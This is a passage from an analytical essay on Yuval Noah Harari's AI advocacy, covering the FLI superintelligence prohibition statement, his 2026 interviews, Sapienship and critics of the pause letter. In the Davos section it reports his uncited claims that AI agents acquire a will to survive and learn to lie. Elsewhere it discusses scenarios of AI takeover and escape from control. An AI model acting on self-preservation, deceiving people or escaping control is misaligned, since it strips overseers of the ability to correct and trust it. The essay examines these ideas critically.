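By late 2025 Harari supported a demand that went much further than his 2023 speeches. On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) released a statement about superintelligence, meaning AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The statement, reproduced in FLI's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will do so safely and keep control of it, and until the public strongly supports it. FLI counted almost 65,000 signatures that month. Harari signed, and warned that superintelligence could destroy the "operating system of human civilization", a phrase he had used about language in 2023.

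This demand covers development, so keeping a superintelligence in the laboratory would not satisfy it. Russell, who also signed, called it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a request for adequate safety measures. That understates the demand, since the text uses the word "prohibition" and sets no date for lifting it. The public condition did not look close to being met either. FLI's own survey, which The Daily Beast cites, found that 64% of Americans thought nobody should make superhuman AI until it was proven safe.

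In the short term, though, the statement may ask for less than the pause letter, which would have stopped the largest training runs at once. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who supports the statement's aim, argued in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that any reasonable version of the prohibition would not substantially affect AI development in the next few years. He took the prohibition to mean that nobody should do something with a substantial chance of directly creating superintelligence, at least under anything like present conditions. Somebody would have to estimate that chance before a training run begins, whereas FLI's earlier threshold was GPT-4, a model that people could use and measure.

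In August 2026 Harari gave an interview to Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor-in-chief of The Economist. In ИноСМИ's *ИИ нас победит* (2026), a Russian translation, he says that AI will take over within ten years if people keep accelerating its development, but that this is not inevitable because humans are still in control. Elon Musk had given Minton Beddoes a similar timeline. Harari agreed that this was likely if present trends continued, but objected to leaders of AI companies who talk as if they could do nothing about it. El Mostrador's *Harari y la inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports that he also told her humanity might have crossed some critical thresholds by 2028.

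He objected to the speed of AI development, but his more specific proposals were mostly about how people use AI. cnyes' *尤瓦爾· 赫拉利:我們正在主動把鑰匙交給AI* (2026), a summary of the interview, reports that he wanted voters to ask politicians whether they would slow the race and what they would do about deepfakes and the sale of AI companions to children. He called for an immediate ban on legal personhood for AI and on systems that pretend to be human. 凤凰网's *《人类简史》作者赫拉利：现在就应抵制赋予AI权利* (2026) reports his fear that AI would join any debate about its own rights and manipulate it, which animals cannot do in debates about animal welfare.

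One of Harari's main examples would be hard to prevent by either pausing training or delaying release. He argued that financial instruments would become too complicated for people to understand, so people would hand more and more decisions to AI. No single release causes this. A bank might have a good reason for handing over each decision, use only systems that passed every safety check, and still end up unable to explain what those systems were doing. Preventing this would require rules about which decisions people must make themselves.

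Harari does not seem to have explained why he moved from opposing a halt to AI development to supporting one for superintelligence. He came nearest at a public event in London on 5 October 2026, when the journalist Maria Ressa asked him whether AI development should stop or pause. The Nerve's *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026) quotes his answer: "This is obviously not what we advocate". He said that AI could do a lot of good in medicine and transport, and that people could concentrate on using the systems they already had but should not race to superintelligence, which he called unsafe. This answer is odd from someone who had signed a letter asking for a pause, even a limited one, but it is fairly close to what the letter proposed, since FLI too would have let people keep using existing models while laboratories stopped building stronger ones.

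His remarks suggest a reason for the change. In April 2023 Harari had already said that artificial general intelligence, AI with abilities as broad as a person's, was not something "that anybody can contain". But he was confident that nobody had built it, and guessed that AI might take about 40 years to reach the level of *Homo sapiens*. By 2026 he was talking about ten years. He also told Ressa that there was no known case of a less intelligent entity controlling a more intelligent one. If a system that nobody can contain is that close, keeping it in a laboratory offers little safety, and it makes sense to object to building it at all. Harari could therefore support a rule on releasing ordinary AI and a ban on developing superintelligence without contradicting himself.

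Harari would still have to answer his own objection from July 2023, that an arms race makes development very difficult to stop. In 2026 he answered that the race is a choice and that calling it inevitable is irresponsible. That is a fair thing to tell the head of an AI company, but it gives a government no way to make its rivals stop too.

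## Harari as messenger and the part played by Sapienship

At a public event in California in October 2024, the journalist Shirin Ghaffary reminded Harari that the pause he had signed for never happened. He answered that the letter was "a PR trick" and that nobody had really expected everybody to stop (Center for Humane Technology, *We Are at a "Turning Point in History"*, 2024). The remark does not explain why he signed, and he may have been making light of a failure in hindsight. But it is consistent with Struckman and Kupiec's study, in which most of the signatories had not expected a pause either, though it is harder to reconcile with FLI's stated hope that the companies would stop.

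Raskin, who was on stage with him, said that people were not talking about AI's risks before the letter and that everyone was afterwards. That is an exaggeration, since AI Impacts had asked hundreds of researchers about extinction the year before. Still, if publicity was the aim, it made sense to recruit a famous historian, even one with no technical expertise.

### What a historian adds

Harari brought the letter an audience that few computer scientists have. Ghaffary introduced him as the author of books that had sold 45 million copies in 65 languages, and a more recent World Economic Forum profile gives the figure as more than 50 million. Journalists also treat his opinions as news. Fortune covered his New York Times essay, and six months later Taylor (2023) devoted an article, *‘Sapiens’ author says AI is an alien threat*, to his latest warning.

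He also drew historical comparisons, some of them useful. Shortly before the California event, somebody told him that ChatGPT had been out for almost two years without changing the world. Harari asked the audience to imagine London in 1832, two years after the first commercial railway opened between Manchester and Liverpool. People could have said the same about trains, which went on to change the economy, geopolitics and even the family. He recalled that Belgium, like almost every country that industrialised, built an empire because people believed that industry could not survive without control of its raw materials and markets. It took generations of suffering for people to learn that this belief was wrong.

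These examples support his point that people can do harm while learning to use a technology, but they can't show that AI will follow the same course. Harari himself said that history has no repeatable experiments. He was criticising companies that call a product safe because they have tested it, when no laboratory can show what will happen once millions of people, political parties and armies have it. The criticism is fair, but it also limits what anyone can learn about AI from steam engines. It creates a problem for the ban on release that he had proposed in 2023, because if no test can show that a tool is safe for a whole society, a ban that lasts until the tool is safe might never end.

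Harari can't offer evidence about how AI models behave. The Hebrew University of Jerusalem's *Prof. Yuval Noah Harari* lists research questions such as whether history has a direction and whether people became happier. The closest topic to AI it lists is the ethics of science and technology. He told Ghaffary that he mostly left ChatGPT to his family and team, and used it a little for translation.

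This matters most when he makes claims about the models themselves. Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026) has the transcript of a speech he gave at Davos in January 2026. He said the last four years had demonstrated that AI agents "can acquire the will to survive" and that AIs had learned to lie, but he cited no experiment for either claim. He added that he had heard that day that AIs had coined a word for humans, "the watchers". A model trained on human writing, including science fiction, might produce such a word without it meaning much. Harari may well be right about lying, but to check, his audience would have to ask the people who test models.

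### Sapienship

Harari founded Sapienship in 2019 with his husband, Itzik Yahav. According to the Democracy & Culture Foundation, Yahav is the company's president and was previously Harari's agent and business partner. Sapienship describes itself on its home page as a "content, research and production company" that advocates for global responsibility. Its stated mission is to promote trust and cooperation by telling the story all people share.

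Sapienship used to describe its purpose in more political terms. *Sapienship Herausforderungen* (Landl, 2022) reproduced the company's aims in German in August 2022. Sapienship wanted to clarify the global conversation and direct attention to three challenges: technological disruption, ecological collapse and global war. Under the first, it asked who would take responsibility for the effects of AI, information technology and bioengineering. The company was therefore interested in AI before ChatGPT existed, and seven months before the pause letter.

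Much of Sapienship's current work is educational. In *Collaborator Spotlight*, published in December 2025 by the science-education website LabXchange, the company's head of education, Nadav Neuman, describes books for children, tools for teachers and a detective game about evolution. Sapienship's four-volume children's history, *Unstoppable Us*, runs from the first humans to AI.

Sapienship's main work on AI is an explainer called "AI – The Alien Among Us". According to the company's home page, the explainer covers the biggest dangers and some "realistic solutions", and connects research on AI with the history of human intelligence, science and global cooperation. The page gives no date for it, so it is unclear whether the explainer existed when Harari signed the letter. Sapienship Lab, the company's teaching site, was running by December 2025. It offers free videos, quizzes, podcasts and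 short "conversation starters" with group activities, and technology is one of its topics. Neuman said the company also planned classroom games about AI and the future of intelligence.

Sapienship spreads Harari's general case about AI, as the explainer shows, but there is no evidence that it campaigned for the pause letter. Neither its home page nor Neuman mentions the letter, though a home page that advertises current projects might not mention an old campaign. The New York Times identified Harari as a founder of Sapienship in the byline of his March 2023 essay, but only to tell readers who he is. When FLI published a statement from him that September, it gave his university and did not mention the company.

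The company also benefits from Harari's fame, since his name helps sell its books. This is a reason to check his claims against other sources, but it doesn't make them wrong.

### The arriving aliens

The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) included statements from Harari and seven other prominent signatories. Harari asked readers to suppose that a fleet of highly intelligent aliens would reach Earth in a few years. The aliens might cure cancer and solve climate change, or they might enslave or exterminate us. He said leading AI experts had given such a warning six months earlier, except that this alien intelligence was coming from "our own laboratories".

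The alien comparison conveys well how unfamiliar an AI's reasoning might be. Harari said AI can make decisions and create ideas in a radically different way from people, so we can't predict what it will do by asking what a sensible person would do. The comparison also conveys urgency, because nobody would wait to learn whether the aliens were friendly before starting to prepare. This is close to Bengio's argument about uncertainty.

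The estimate of "a few years" was much shorter than the one Harari gave in April, when he guessed that AI would take about 40 years to reach human level. The two estimates are compatible only if AI could take control well before it matched people at everything, which he thought possible.

Russell also used aliens in the same FLI publication. He had made up an email from a superior alien civilisation announcing its arrival, and humanity answers with an out-of-office reply. His joke is about governments that ignore a warning, and it depends much less on what the aliens are like.

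Harari's version is misleading about who is responsible. Companies choose to train AI models and then sell access to them, whereas nobody on Earth decides whether an alien fleet sets off or makes money from its arrival. People who think of AI as an invasion will think mainly about defence, when the obvious first step is to ask the people building it to stop. The phrase "our own laboratories" corrects this only slightly, because it makes the laboratories sound like everyone's. In the version Taylor quoted in Fortune, the aliens were "coming from California", which at least points to an industry.

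The comparison also fits badly with one of Harari's better arguments. He fears that people will trust AI because it talks like a friend and serves them well, whereas people would distrust a hostile fleet.

By 2024 he was also comparing AIs to immigrants. At Davos he told political and business leaders that millions of AI immigrants would take jobs, change every country's culture and probably be loyal to "some corporation or government across the ocean". This improves on the fleet comparison in one respect, because governments can decide whom to admit and companies are now included. But it relies on people's suspicion of human immigrants, even though Harari said he was not sure those suspicions were true of all of them. It also understates the role of a company, which builds the AI, owns it and can change it.

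### The critics

Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell were among the letter's sharpest critics, although it had cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", their 2021 paper on the risks of large language models. In a statement that week, quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but said that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these and turned the discussion towards imaginary digital minds. *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, argues that the harms are already here and result from what people and corporations do, so regulation should concentrate on transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labour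 practices.

Mitchell, by then chief ethical scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, went further in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, saying the letter took many questionable ideas for granted and promoted a narrative that benefits FLI's supporters. Reuters noted that the Musk Foundation was a major donor to FLI. Mitchell also said, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't ..."

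FLI's best reply is that the letter was about corporate conduct from the start. OpenAI had remarked that limits might matter "at some point", and FLI replied, "That point is now" (Daily Nous, *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems*, 2023). The letter's demands for audits and liability were also aimed at companies. Anthony Aguirre, FLI's executive director, said in September 2023 that the letter "wasn't just a warning" but had proposed policies. By then FLI wanted developers to prove that powerful systems were safe before being licensed to deploy them, which is close to Harari's proposal for controlling releases.

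This answers the charge that the letter ignored companies, but not the charge about emphasis. The letter asked for nothing on labour practices, and most readers will remember the nonhuman minds better than the liability rules. Harari's emphasis was similar. In his New York Times essay, he and his co-authors wrote that a race to dominate the market should not set the speed at which companies deploy AI, but six months later he was talking about spaceships.

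In *Yuval Noah Harari's Apocalyptic Vision*, an essay for The Atlantic, the historian Daniel Immerwahr (2024) expresses doubts about Harari as a messenger. He writes that Silicon Valley reveres Harari. Bill Gates endorsed *Sapiens*, Mark Zuckerberg promoted it, and when Jeff Bezos testified to Congress, two of the six books on a shelf behind him were Harari's. Immerwahr writes that Harari employs about 15 people to organise his affairs and promote his ideas. The question in the essay's subtitle is whether Harari's alarming warning helps us avoid the dangers of AI.

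Harari did offer some specific remedies that autumn. He told Ghaffary that governments should ban fake humans, and that companies should be liable when their algorithms promote a hateful conspiracy theory, but not when a user posts it. He also wanted an international institution to study AI and tell every country what was happening, because regulators need "eyes" before they need "teeth". He argued that compliance with a treaty to do this would be easy to check, since anyone can see whether a government has paid its share. Ghaffary pointed out that the existing institutes were small, putting the US institute's funding at about $10 million, against $6.5 billion for OpenAI.

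The liability rule is the best of these, because it separates the company's choices from the user's speech and gives the company a reason to change those choices. The institution is less convincing, because Harari said a few companies held almost all the knowledge about AI, and government funding does not oblige them to share it. His warnings can therefore help with harms from products people already use. They help much less with the risk of losing control of a superintelligence, because he has no practical plan for achieving what he demands.

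The French philosopher Koenig attacked the letter's premise in a newspaper column, where he credited Harari as a co-author, although Harari had only signed it. Koenig thought the petitioners mainly feared that an AI with a form of consciousness would escape its creators and destroy life on Earth. He called this an old science-fiction fantasy. Following the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, he argued that people can give things meaning and make decisions because they have living bodies, so a superintelligence could not "want" good or evil.

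Koenig's criticism mostly doesn't apply to Harari, whose case never required a conscious machine. He said at Davos that there is "zero evidence that AIs can feel anything". A system can also do harm without wanting anything in the human sense. In Harari's account of social media, companies set an algorithm to increase engagement, and it found that outrage worked. But Harari's wording sometimes invites the misunderstanding. In 2024 he spoke of decisions coming from "a non-human consciousness", and the "will to survive" he mentioned at Davos sounds much like the wanting that Koenig thinks impossible.

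The two men largely agree on what to fear instead. Koenig called generative AI a cognitive nuclear bomb, because its answers look authoritative but nobody can trace how it reached them. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, the reply was not entirely false but approximate throughout. He thought AI might destroy the idea of truth, and with it any shared knowledge, which was much the same as what Harari had been warning about. Koenig wanted governments to intervene quickly.

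### His audiences in 2026

Harari now speaks to heads of government, paying audiences and the AI industry. At Davos, he asked leaders whether their countries would recognise AIs as legal persons. He explained that corporations already have this status, but people make a corporation's decisions, while an AI might soon run a company without any executives or shareholders. If AIs were legal persons, a developer could try to blame the AI for harm that the developer's own product had caused, but Harari's speech concentrated on the AI's independence.

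He was harder on companies in an interview with Nicola Abé in Lisbon that summer. According to the introduction to the Slovenian version, Mladina's *Ko se ločita kapitalizem in človeštvo* (2026), he explains why people should fear American technology companies more than killer robots. The headline of the Spanish version, *A las grandes tecnológicas la compasión, la empatía o la democracia les* (Abe, 2026), comes from his remark that big technology companies regard compassion, empathy and democracy as irrelevant.

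The October event with Maria Ressa filled a London chapel that holds 900. The journalist Carole Cadwalladr, who hosted it, writes in The Nerve that she is sceptical of AI doomers but that Harari correctly identified the threat from Silicon Valley in 2015. When she tried to end the evening, people shouted questions from the floor. Harari called the race to superintelligence "ideological, almost religious". This describes the problem better than comparing it to an approaching fleet, because people who believe in an ideology could change their minds.

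Six weeks later, Harari appeared in The Humanist Review, a magazine that belongs to Microsoft, one of the companies in the AI race. *On the Eve of Abundance* (2026), published on Microsoft's site, is a conversation between him and Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI. The two had also debated in September 2023, and Harari's video of that debate had more than 850,000 views. Microsoft describes the new conversation as a discussion of whether much greater intelligence will help us understand ourselves or make the world harder to comprehend, but its description does not mention what the company should be held accountable for.

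In *Harari ve Suleyman’ın Yapay Zekâ Beklentisi*, an article on a left-wing Turkish website, Kalaycı (2026) took the conversation as proof that bourgeois history writing and monopoly capital share an ideology. That goes too far, because talking to an executive doesn't mean agreeing with one, and anyone who wants the companies to slow down has to talk to them at some point. But Microsoft also benefits from publishing a well-known critic, because it looks open to criticism without committing to anything.

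Harari blames companies more directly than he did in 2023, when he and his co-authors wrote mostly of a race and a market, but it is less clear that he asks more of them. His most precise demand, that companies be liable for what their algorithms promote, dates from 2024, and the question he pressed at Davos was for governments.
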